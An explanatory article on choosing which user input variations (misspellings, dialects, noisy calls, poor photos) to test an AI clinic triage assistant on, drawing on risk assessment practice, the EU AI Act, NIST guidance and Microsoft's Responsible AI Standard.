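# Using a deployment risk assessment to choose which user input variations an AI model is tested on

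## What has to be decided before testing

Robustness testing checks whether an AI system still does its job when its inputs vary. People misspell words, write in dialect, phone from noisy streets and send blurred photos, and a system that works well on clean input may do worse on any of these. A team can't test every variation, so it has to choose which ones to include. One way is to base the choice on a deployment risk assessment, a structured study of one planned use of one system. The assessment covers who will send requests, in what forms and how often, and what happens to people when the system gets one wrong.

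The approach comes from ordinary software testing. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), calls it risk-based testing: a team selects and prioritises its tests by analysing what could go wrong. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, applies the same approach in a technical specification on testing AI systems. The choice of tests is harder for AI partly because a learned model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, as Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Engineers can reason about much of a conventional program from its code, but they cannot tell from a model's design, for example, that it handles Glaswegian and fails on text-message abbreviations.

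### A clinic assistant and its inputs

In a hypothetical example, a group of clinics runs an AI assistant that handles 100,000 contacts a month. Patients reach it by typed message, phone call or photo, and it advises each of them either to book an appointment or to look after the problem at home. A serious failure is advice to stay home when the patient needs an appointment. The opposite error wastes an appointment and the patient's time, and the clinics count it separately. They have to count it because an assistant that told every patient to book an appointment would never commit a serious failure but would be useless. The company that builds the assistant is the provider, and the clinic group is the deployer. The assessment needs the provider's knowledge of the model and the deployer's knowledge of the patients.

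Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They gave cases to language models and doctors and asked whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, or needed a test or referral. They scored missed care separately from unnecessary care. The cases were all text, so a clinic that also accepts phone calls and photos needs other evidence for those inputs.

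An input variation is a difference in how a request reaches the system. The obvious ones in typed messages are typing slips, autocorrect errors, missing punctuation, abbreviations, regional words and the grammar of people writing in a second language. Messages also range in length from "rash 3 days help" to a page of family history. Some patients mix two languages in a sentence or spell one language in the letters of another. *Script Gap* (2025), on the triage of messages about mothers and newborns in India, covers both. Tone varies too. Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote the same case once in emotional, colloquial language and once in a hesitant, anxious voice.

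Phone callers differ in accent, pace and age, and illness can change their voices. Calls may also include traffic or television noise, a weak line, or a daughter speaking for her father while he corrects her from across the room. A breathless caller may be harder for speech recognition software to transcribe and is also more likely to need an appointment, so a team cannot assume that the difficulty of an input is unrelated to the urgency of the case.

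Jiang, Flynn and colleagues (2022), in *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, say that the quality of a patient's photo may depend on the camera, on how well the patient understands clinical photography and on whether anyone is there to help. They suggest reminding people about lighting, field of view and focus. *Feasibility study of mobile phone photography as a possible outcome measure* includes shadow, angle and position among its criteria for patients' phone pictures. Clinicians' pictures can have faults too. *Factors Contributing to Diagnostic Discordance Between Store-and-Forward Teledermatology Consultations and In-Person Visits* lists glare from bright light and views that cut off part of the affected area.

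The team has to decide what a correct answer would be for each input variation before it can count failures. Some changes of wording don't belong on the list of variations because they change the facts being reported. For example, a patient who writes "a bit of heartburn" instead of "tightness in my chest" is describing a different symptom, so the right advice may also be different. If a photo is too dark to show anything, the correct response is to ask for another one.

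### Why nobody can test every combination

Consider only patients who type a message and attach a photo, and only six factors: spelling, language variety, message length, tone, lighting and focus. Give each factor four levels, so that lighting, for instance, is even, dim, shadowed or glaring. The number of combinations is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁶ = 4,096.

A seventh factor would raise the number of combinations from 4,096 to 16,384. Each combination also needs many requests, because a failure rate can't be measured from one request. Even without phone calls, testing the 4,096 combinations with 300 requests each would take 1,228,800 requests, more than the assistant receives in a year. If a clinician took two minutes to judge each answer, the judging would take 40,960 hours, over twenty years of full-time work.

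Software can now write the variants, run them and mark the answers, which makes larger test sets practical. But people still have to check that the variants resemble what patients send and that the automatic marking agrees with clinicians. The levels are also a simplification, since spelling has no natural division into four grades. And even with a table of all 4,096 failure rates, the clinics could not decide whether to go live without knowing which rows their patients fall into.

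*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the same premise, that exhaustive testing is nearly always impossible, and covers smaller combinations instead, which takes fewer tests. The clinic's six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 240 pairings to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. The method was developed for conventional software, where faults tend to need only a few conditions together, and whether the same is true of learned models is an open question. It also gives a pairing that occurs every day the same weight as one that occurs once a year, so the weights have to come from another source.

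### Risk, severity and the threshold

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". (The framework that contains this definition is under revision.) Here it means how well the system keeps performing its task when its inputs vary. An assistant that gives equally bad advice on clean and misspelled messages is robust to misspelling in this sense, so the clinics need the failure rate on clean input as well as the increase that a variation causes.

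Khlaaf distinguishes between hazard and risk, which people often confuse. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the assistant interpreting a dialect word for "pain" as "tiredness". Risk combines the probability of that hazard with the severity of its consequences. A risk assessment identifies and evaluates risks for a particular system, while risk management is the organisation's continuing process around that assessment. Khlaaf argues that the assessment should be tied to one application because a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its risks in the abstract.

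A failure's severity doesn't indicate how often it occurs. Severity also isn't determined by the misspelling, since the same dropped letter can occur in a message about a wart and in one about chest pain. Khlaaf sorts harms into four categories, from catastrophic, which includes death and permanent total disability, to minor, where an injury or error leaves no long-term harm. The clinic's "serious failure" could fall into any of them, depending on what the patient has, and the clinics may well want to report missed emergencies separately.

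The acceptance threshold is the failure rate above which the system does not go live for that use. The team sets it before testing because people who have already seen a result can easily decide that it is good enough. NIST leaves threshold values to human judgement. With 100,000 contacts a month, a rate of one serious failure per 1,000 contacts would mean that the assistant wrongly tells 100 patients a month to stay home. If 20,000 of those contacts come from people who need an appointment, the same 100 failures would be one in 200 of the contacts where this failure can cause harm. A threshold is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which contacts the rate is based on.

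It also has to state how sure the team must be. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, works through a hypothetical billing-support system. The rule is to accept it only if the upper 95% confidence bound on failures of severity 3 or worse lies below 2.5% of conversations. In the example the tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the system does not pass, although the estimate alone looks fine. That does not prove the true rate is above 2.5%; the evidence is too thin to rule it out. (Zhao's severity scale rises with harm, whereas category 1 is the worst on Khlaaf's. A clinic would be wise to write its categories out in words.)

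### Honest variation and attacks

The same text can come from ordinary variation or from an attack. A patient with shaking hands may type "chst pian", and a prankster may send the same text while trying misspellings until the assistant gives absurd advice. Honest users do not pick their typing errors to suit the model's weak points, whereas attackers look for those weak points and return to them. Attackers also adapt to defences, as Zhao notes, so the risk they pose need not follow the pattern of normal use.

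This matters a great deal for a method that relies on frequency. The clinics can reasonably give low priority to an odd form of input that appears once in 50,000 contacts, unless it is a working attack, which could become common a day after someone posts it online. Attacks therefore need their own analysis, which starts from what an adversary could want and do. Khlaaf similarly separates safety, which concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, from security, which protects the system from hostile action. The European Commission's *Article 15*, the AI Act's provision on robustness in high-risk systems, has one paragraph on errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people, and another on outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities.

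Research on image models draws a similar distinction between adversarial examples and natural variation. An adversarial example is a picture with artificial noise added, so slight that a person sees the same picture but the model gets it wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes natural variation as including changes that the mathematical limits on such noise cannot capture, so protecting a model against adversarial noise does not ensure that it can handle natural variation.

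A few cases fall in between. Patients may learn that the word "chest" gets them seen sooner and start to use it. They mean no harm to the system, but they now choose their words in response to its behaviour, so last year's messages no longer show how often the word will occur.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

Providers usually publish benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed marking scheme. Zhao argues that a high score on medical questions can't replace a clinic's own risk assessment, because the score summarises behaviour on selected tasks, while the clinic needs to know the probability of failure in future use under stated conditions.

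Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, call a benchmark complete for a decision only if the same decision is right for all systems with the same benchmark evidence. For example, two assistants might have identical scores on neatly written cases, but one of them fails on noisy phone calls. The clinics should refuse that one and accept the other, but they cannot tell from the scores which is which. An accurate, well-made benchmark can still be incomplete in this sense.

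*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the question of whether a test reflects real use into content, task and context. For the clinics, the content differs because a patient's own message is less tidy than an exam vignette. The task differs if the benchmark tests diagnosis but the assistant has to say whether to book an appointment. Context is the setting in which the test takes place, and the paper uses "context validity" to mean whether a measurement from one setting holds in another. A provider may test the bare model through a programming interface, while patients reach it through a phone line, a speech recogniser and the clinic's own instructions. The clinics have to test the whole arrangement that patients use. Benchmarks still help a clinic choose which models to consider, and they can suggest which variations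 deserve a closer look.

### From a list of variations to a decision

The work runs in six steps, each of which uses what came out of the ones before.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Find the variations | Facts about users, channels and surroundings; past contacts | A list of variations and their levels |
| Estimate frequency | The list; a sample of real contacts | Each variation's share of contacts, with a margin of error |
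| Measure the effect | Matched requests in plain and varied form; published findings | The rise in serious failures under each variation |
| Rank | Frequency, effect and severity | Variations in order of risk |
| Test | The top of the ranking; the threshold; the budget | Failure rates with their uncertainty, and a decision on release |
| Deal with what was left out | Every variation without a full test | A recorded decision on each one |

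Street noise on phone calls illustrates the steps. Reception staff mention it, and the team checks that such calls fall within the assistant's operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for, before adding it to the list. Someone then listens to a sample of calls and counts how many have traffic in the background. That share becomes one entry in the operational profile, which lists the probability of each condition and request. Next, the team plays the same scripted calls to the assistant with and without the noise and compares the advice it gives.

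A small comparison is enough for this third step, which looks circular because it uses testing to decide what to test. Zhao distinguishes testing to find failures from testing to estimate how often they will happen in use, and this early comparison is the first kind. The team can deliberately pick difficult calls and stop once it is clear whether noise matters much. It cannot report the result as the failure rate patients will encounter, because the calls were not chosen to be typical.

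A team can rank the variations by multiplying likelihood by impact, the quantitative method that ISTQB describes, or by placing each variation in a grid of rough categories. Either way, a common variation that doesn't change the advice ranks lower, as does a rare one with serious effects. Frequent noise that leads the model to advise rest in urgent cases would rank near the top and receive a full test against the threshold.

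The clinics might decide not to test the model on satellite phone calls. They could instead route these calls to a nurse, watch for them after release, or accept the risk and record who accepted it. According to ISTQB, even a shortage of time or money can be a valid reason to stop testing if the stakeholders have reviewed the remaining risk and agreed to go live with it.

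## What laws, standards and company rules require

Most published rules on AI require an organisation to assess risks and run tests, but few require it to use the risk assessment to choose test inputs. The most explicit procedure is in version 2 of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard*, published in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). The Standard is company policy and binds only Microsoft's own teams when they build AI systems, though any organisation can copy it.

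Each team writes an impact assessment, typically while still defining the product, and reviewers approve the assessment before development starts. The team updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. In a blog post introducing the Standard, Microsoft (2022) acknowledged that it had earlier released speech-to-text software after tests that did not cover the diversity of users' speech.

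### Operational factors and their ranges

Goal RS1 is the part of the Standard closest to robustness testing. It covers operational factors, which are conditions of use that affect performance, such as background noise or image resolution. The team first writes down a definition of reliable and safe behaviour for the system and an acceptable overall error rate for its intended uses. It then identifies the factors it has to manage, including input quality, and sets an acceptable range for each. It also sets an error rate that the system must meet within those ranges.

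The team also names any use that needs extra factors, narrower ranges or lower rates of false positives and false negatives. For example, if the clinic assistant also answers questions about opening hours, a noisy line may be good enough for those questions but not for a description of chest pain.

RS1 also requires the team to check that its training and test data represent the intended uses, the operational factors and an appropriate range of settings for each factor. This requirement connects the assessment to the test inputs. For the clinic, a few entries might look like this (the ranges are invented):

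| Operational factor | Acceptable range | What the test data must then include |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise on calls | Speech at least 10 decibels louder than the noise | Calls from quiet rooms, and calls close to the 10-decibel limit |
| Photo quality | A clinician can make out the edge of the affected skin | Dim, shadowed and slightly blurred photos as well as good ones |
| Language of typed messages | English, or English mixed with Polish | Messages of both kinds, some from people writing in a second language |

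The team then writes an evaluation plan, which must specify the test environment. It runs the evaluation, records the results and decides how often to repeat it. If the system fails within the stated ranges, the team works on the fault. If the system still doesn't meet the team's criteria, the team must reconsider the intended uses. Customers receive the results, the findings on the data and a list of unsupported uses. Elsewhere, the Standard recommends failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing what can go wrong, and requires a decision on any operational factor discovered later.

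RS1 doesn't require an estimate of how often each condition occurs. A range tells the team which inputs the system should handle, but not how many of the tests to spend on each part of the range. The error rate has a related weakness, because RS1 asks for a rate for the system within the ranges and not for a separate rate for each factor. Take again the 20,000 monthly contacts from people who need an appointment, and suppose that the clinics accept a serious failure in at most 0.5% of them. If 1,000 of these contacts are noisy calls with a failure rate of 4%, and the other 19,000 have a rate of 0.3%, the number of failures is

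1,000 × 0.04 + 19,000 × 0.003 = 40 + 57 = 97.

That is 0.485% of 20,000, so the assistant passes, even though it fails noisy callers about 13 times as often as other callers. A team following RS1 can avoid this by reporting each factor separately, but RS1 doesn't require it.

### Groups at risk of worse service

Goal F1 requires separate results for groups of people. It applies where the quality of service might differ between demographic groups and Microsoft could remedy that by building the system differently. The team identifies and prioritises the groups at risk, given the system's intended uses and where it will operate. The team has to consider groups defined by one characteristic, such as patients over 75, and by several, such as patients over 75 who speak Punjabi at home. It checks whether its data include these groups and collects more where they don't.

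For each metric, the team documents any minimum level that every group should reach and the largest difference between groups that it will accept, in absolute or relative terms. The choice between absolute and relative can change whether a system passes. If the assistant fails 0.4% of one group and 0.8% of another, the absolute difference is 0.4 percentage points, but people in the second group are twice as likely to get dangerous advice. A system that is equally bad for everyone would also pass a limit on the difference. A minimum level would rule it out, but the phrase "any target minimum performance level" seems to make the minimum optional.

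When the system misses a target for a group, the team has to reconsider the system's design, including its training data. It then documents any "justifiable factors" behind the shortfall or the differences that remain. The Standard's examples are background noise and image resolution. I would be wary of this provision in a clinic.

If many older patients call from care homes where a television is on, the noise may fully explain why the assistant serves them worse, but they still get worse advice. If noise is common in one group's calls, that is a reason to test those calls more heavily. F1 does at least require the team to tell customers which groups the assistant may serve worse and which factors account for it.

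Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. The new version, described in the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, has a Developer Chapter and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter, which covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses. Under the Deployer Chapter, teams evaluate the risks from how people will use the application in practice, including the risk that it is not robust enough. Where appropriate, they estimate potential impact and likelihood, which RS1 left out in 2022. They also record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. The report outlines the new requirements without reprinting them, so the 2022 text is still more useful to a team that wants a procedure to follow.

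### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also binds companies outside the EU that place systems on the EU market. Its requirements on risk management, data and robustness apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage, or because it is, or is part of, a product that EU safety law already regulates. Whether the clinic's assistant is high-risk would therefore depend on its intended purpose and on whether it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

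The European Commission's *Article 9*, the Act's provision on risk management, requires the provider to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that intended use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and evaluate further risks that appear in data gathered after release. It must then take measures to address these risks, and the remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

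Article 9 requires providers to test a system to find the most suitable measures against its risks and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. They must test before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose. A provider that sets its threshold after seeing the results would not comply. The article sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't specify which inputs to test.

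The European Commission's *Article 10* requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The data must also take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting", as far as the intended purpose requires. For a clinic in Glasgow, that is a good argument for including Glaswegian speech. The provider also has to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to close them.

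Articles 9 and 10 can require different test data. A representative sample of 1,000 contacts would contain about two examples of an input variation that occurs in 0.2% of contacts, which is far too few to measure a failure rate. If the risk analysis suggests that this variation is dangerous, the provider needs more examples. Neither article explains how to combine the two requirements. One workable reading is to keep a representative test set and add a second set for the risks that it covers thinly. Article 10 supports this reading by allowing several data sets together to meet its criteria. A provider can therefore derive a link between the risk assessment and the choice of test inputs from the two articles, but no sentence in the Act explicitly requires it.

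Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that come from interaction with people (Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act). Misspelled messages and noisy calls fit that description well. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, which for the clinic could mean passing an unclear call to a nurse. It doesn't define an appropriate level of robustness or a way to measure it, but it requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

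### Dates and the draft European standard

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date in July 2026. The requirements now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, Annex III systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could matter to a publicly run clinic.

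Late technical standards were one cause of the delay. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) link the late standards, and late national supervisory arrangements, to a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected. Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

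prEN 18228, the standard meant to support Article 9, is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued it as *AI Risk Management* (2026) for comment in May 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives 30 July as the end of the consultation, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November as the dates of the German enquiry. The comments may still change the text. As of July, the companion drafts on bias and data quality, which bear on Article 10, had not reached public consultation.

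The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, like the Act, lets them choose the levels. Its chapters cover risk analysis, risk evaluation, testing and risk control, in that order. The test plan belongs in the same file as the risk records, so a reviewer can at least compare the hazards with the tests. This links the assessment and the tests more closely than the Act does.

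The draft also repeats definitions from the Act that affect which input variations a provider must assess. A system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes any use outside that purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour, and a note in the draft adds that misuse can be unintentional. If a provider specifies that patients should send only sharp, well-lit photos, it still has to estimate the risk from blurred ones, because patients will foreseeably send them anyway.

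### American guidance and international standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In Map, an organisation documents the system's intended purpose, expected users and setting. It also estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on expected use, experience with similar systems, incident reports and feedback from outsiders. In Measure, it chooses metrics for the risks it found in Map, starting with the most significant, and records any risks it will not or cannot measure.

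The framework explicitly links risks to measurements, including the order of priority, but its link to particular test inputs is looser. Measure calls for evidence that the system performs well under conditions similar to those of deployment, and for a record of how far the results generalise. The clinics could infer that they need noisy calls in the test set, but they would have to work out for themselves which noises to include and how many calls to test.

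The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what makers should submit when they seek permission to sell such a device. FDA guidance does not bind companies, although the medical device laws behind it do. The draft recommends a risk assessment and validation on data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use, with results for relevant subgroups. The link between the risk assessment and the choice of test inputs is again mostly implicit. It is strongest where a maker adds a safeguard against a known hazard, such as a filter that rejects unusable photos, because the maker then needs evidence that the safeguard works on such photos.

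ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Their risk-based specification for testing AI systems adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing. It explicitly links risks to tests, but turning it into a list of inputs for a clinic requires facts about the clinic's patients that a general specification cannot include. The European draft takes its definitions of testing and test plan from the same series, so a team that uses both can use the same terms.

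### What the provider knows and what the deployer knows

All these rules face the same practical difficulty, which is that the necessary facts sit in two organisations. The provider knows how it trained and tested the model and where the model tends to fail. The deployer knows who its users are, how they get in touch and what happens to them after bad advice. Suppose the provider has found that a dialect raises the serious failure rate from 0.5% to 2%, while the clinics know that 8% of their patients write in that dialect. Among the 20,000 monthly contacts from people who need an appointment, and assuming the same share of dialect writers, the dialect would cause

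20,000 × 0.08 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 24

additional serious failures a month. Neither organisation can calculate the 24 without the other's figure.

The AI Act places most of the duties on the provider:

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before use | Required for every high-risk system | Some must assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Choose suitable test data | Required | No general duty |
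| Set thresholds and test before release | Required | No general duty |
| Explain limits and conditions of use | Must put them in the instructions | Must follow the instructions |
| Watch performance in use | Must collect and analyse data | Must monitor, and inform the provider where relevant |

The provider is responsible for testing but knows the users only indirectly. Article 9 requires it to consider the deployer's expected knowledge and training and the "presumable context" of use, so it can work from an informed guess about the clinics. That guess may be poor if the provider sells one assistant to both a city hospital and a group of rural practices. Microsoft's 2022 Standard recommends interviewing customers about the operational factors and how they vary.

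Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the provider's instructions to deployers must state the system's expected accuracy and robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups and specify the input data. The clinics can compare this information with what they know about their patients. Deployers must also ensure that input data are relevant and representative, but only to the extent that they control the data. A clinic controls its phone system and upload form but has little control over how patients spell.

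Smuha notes that deployers that are public authorities, or that use high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before use. The assessment describes the groups that the system is likely to affect and the harms they could suffer, which is much of what a provider would want to know when choosing test inputs. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but the Act does not require it to send them to the provider. The clinics could agree by contract to share facts about their patients with the provider in return for test results broken down by input variation.

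Under the Act, a provider can also be an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A clinic group that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own brand could therefore be both provider and deployer, and would then have to do the testing as well as the monitoring.

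## Finding the variations users are likely to supply

It is better to start with the conditions in which people will use the assistant, because those conditions cause many of the variations in their input. A patient who phones from a bus adds engine noise to the call, and one who photographs a rash in bed at night sends a dark picture. A team that starts by brainstorming will probably list the variations its own members produce, such as typing slips.

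### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from SAE J3016, a standard on driving automation. The domain is the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A carmaker might limit a system to motorways in daylight and dry weather.

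Under guidance from the University of York, the maker must then demonstrate that the vehicle can drive safely within the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control back to the driver. A maker that cannot demonstrate enough safety may have to narrow the conditions. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* arranges the conditions in a hierarchy. It treats the domain of a fully automated car, one that can drive everywhere, as unlimited.

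To tie each risk assessment to one application, Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that assessors define an operational design domain for AI systems of every kind. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Her version has five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Entries for the clinic assistant |
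|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health |
| Users | Everyone with a part in the system, including people who label data or check outputs | Patients, relatives who call for them, nurses who take over |
| Vector | The route by which a hazard arises or spreads, such as a sensor, data, the model or an interface | Phone line, speech recogniser, message box, photo upload |
| Protected characteristics | Nineteen entries, among them age, disability, language and health status | All of them, at least to begin with |
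| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, money and equipment | Patient records, the assistant's components |

Driving domains include physical surroundings, but Khlaaf's baseline list has no category for them, so the clinics could easily overlook input variations caused by a dim bedroom or a noisy street. She encourages organisations to add their own categories, and the clinics should add one for surroundings.

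The assessor then combines the categories and asks what could go wrong with each combination. For the clinics, 19 protected characteristics and three channels (messages, calls and photos) give 57 combinations, which a team could discuss in under five hours at five minutes each. Many will reveal no risk. Marital status, for example, is unlikely to affect a photo. But Khlaaf requires assessors to consider every category even where they see no risk, which can reveal variations they might otherwise miss. For example, combining "disability" with "phone call" leads to stammering, which a team of fluent speakers might not have thought of.

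Each hazard gets a row in a table. One of Khlaaf's own examples concerns software that classifies skin cancer, and it appears here beside a possible row for the clinics:

| Field | Khlaaf's example | Clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design, model training | System design, speech recognition |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups | The recogniser treats a long silence as the end of the caller's answer |
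| Trigger event | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin | A caller stammers and gets stuck before the word "chest" |
| Application | Human health | Human health |
| Users | End user | End user |
| Vector | Training data | Interface |
| Protected characteristic | Race | Disability |
| Assets | Data | Speech recogniser |
| Potential effects | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer | The assistant hears only "I've got a pain in my" and advises rest |

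The full template also has columns for a risk score, recommended mitigations and the score after those mitigations. The trigger event column is the most useful for listing variations, because it describes what sets off each hazard. The team has to pick out the triggers that users supply, since some triggers are not inputs. For example, another of Khlaaf's rows concerns a calculation error inside a self-driving car's software, which no choice of user inputs would cover.

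### Differences to ignore and differences to use

The team has to sort its candidate variations before it can judge the assistant's answers, because some features of a patient's voice should change the advice the patient gets and others, such as a stammer, should not. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, makes this distinction in its service cards, which describe what an AI service is for and how well it performs. It calls differences that the system must respond to "intrinsic variation" and differences that it should ignore "confounding variation".

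The distinction appears in the card for a service that detects abusive speech in recordings, such as voice chat from online games. Vocabulary, slang, grammar, pronunciation and tone are intrinsic because they help separate abuse from harmless talk. Tone matters, for example, because a player can say "nice one" as praise or as an insult. Dialects, accents, background noise, echo, recording devices and overlapping speech are confounding.

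Tone should not affect the output when the task is only to write down the words, since "nice one" gives the same transcript in any tone. AWS's *Amazon Transcribe* (2024), the card for a transcription service, accordingly sets the goal that the service should work well across speakers' intonations. Whether a feature should affect the output can therefore change with the task.

Amazon's cards are not entirely consistent about this. The card for HealthScribe, a service that transcribes medical consultations and drafts notes from them, lists tone as intrinsic even for speech recognition (AWS (2025)). It defines intrinsic variation as variation inherent to the speaker and the content of the speech, but it classes accents as confounding, although a regional accent is also inherent to the speaker. Similarly, the abuse detector's card puts pronunciation and accent in different categories, although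 an accent consists largely of pronunciation.

A team can avoid these difficulties by asking about the output. It changes one feature of an input, keeps everything else the same, and asks whether the correct response changes. If it doesn't, the variation is confounding, and the changed input is a meaning-preserving variant of the original. Applied to a phone call, the question gives these answers:

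| Feature of the call | Writing down the words | Detecting abuse | Advising a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry tone | Ignore | Use | Ignore |
| Traffic noise | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Breathlessness | Ignore | Ignore | Use |

Breathlessness is a difficult case because the clinic assistant performs two of these tasks in succession. A speech recogniser transcribes the call, and a language model gives advice based on the transcript. If the recogniser handles breathless speech perfectly, the transcript will be clean and the language model will receive no sign that the caller is struggling for air. The clinics therefore have to classify each variation by how it should affect the final advice, not by how it should affect a single component.

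They should also be careful about borrowing a provider's classification. The HealthScribe card lists contradictions within a conversation as a confounding factor for its summaries, but when a patient at the clinics first denies chest pain and later mentions it, the assistant has good reason to ask another question.

Confounding variation also differs between deployments of the same service. AWS contrasts a contact centre with captions for instructional videos. The contact centre can expect two speakers, each on a separate channel and close to the microphone, with a lot of noise from the caller's home and the operator's workplace. The videos have several speakers on one channel, who mostly follow a script and hesitate less but use more jargon. The clinics' calls resemble the contact centre's, so the clinics would learn little from good results on scripted speech about how well the service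 handles callers who pause, restart and talk over a television.

### Where to look for candidates

The team needs facts about patients to answer the questions raised by the hazard table. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) lists focus groups, shadowing, surveys and system analytics among the acceptable kinds of evidence that a system suits its purpose. The team can use the same methods to learn how people send their requests. The guide also includes a closely relevant prompt about whether any types or ranges of input are unsuitable for the system.

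Interviews are an easy place to start. Patients can explain why they send a photo instead of calling, and whether a daughter or a neighbour types for them. They are less reliable on their own spelling, because people rarely notice their own errors, so the interviewer can ask to see a few old messages. People who find it difficult to speak, or to speak English, are also less likely to volunteer, which is a harder problem to solve. Microsoft recommends that teams also consult specialists in the field and members of the groups at risk of worse service. The company learned from its work on speech-to-text to bring experts in early, partly to understand what might explain differences in performance. For the clinics, a speech therapist could describe forms of stammering that few patients would mention in an interview.

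Support records show where patients have already had difficulty, but staff tend to tidy up what they write down. A Glaswegian patient may type "ma airm's aw rid", and the receptionist records "red arm". The note loses the dialect, so the team needs the original message. Complaints are also limited because people only complain about failures they notice. Callers will know something is wrong if the assistant repeatedly asks them to speak up, but they may not if it gives them mistaken advice clearly and confidently.

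Incident reports record harm, so they are valuable for judging severity. But they depend on someone connecting the harm with the assistant, and on someone keeping the recording or photo that led to it. A new assistant has no incidents of its own, so the team has to look at incidents involving similar systems. Outside testers can also help. Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, an account by academics who work with AWS, describes scientists, journalists and non-profit groups who test AI services on data they have gathered themselves, typically without the developer's knowledge. Some companies now invite such work through "bias bounties", which reward people for finding biases in a model. These testers look for weaknesses on purpose, so even a long list of findings doesn't show that users often supply such inputs.

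Device and language statistics include even people who have never contacted the clinics. They can show that many local residents have Polish as their main language or use older phones, but not whether those residents write to a doctor in Polish, English or a mixture, or take photos in poor light. Demographic figures are also a poor substitute for information about speech. Amazon Science points out that accents are at best weakly associated with ancestry and usually reveal nothing about age or gender. One person's speech also varies with stress and fatigue, and both are likely when somebody phones about a worrying symptom.

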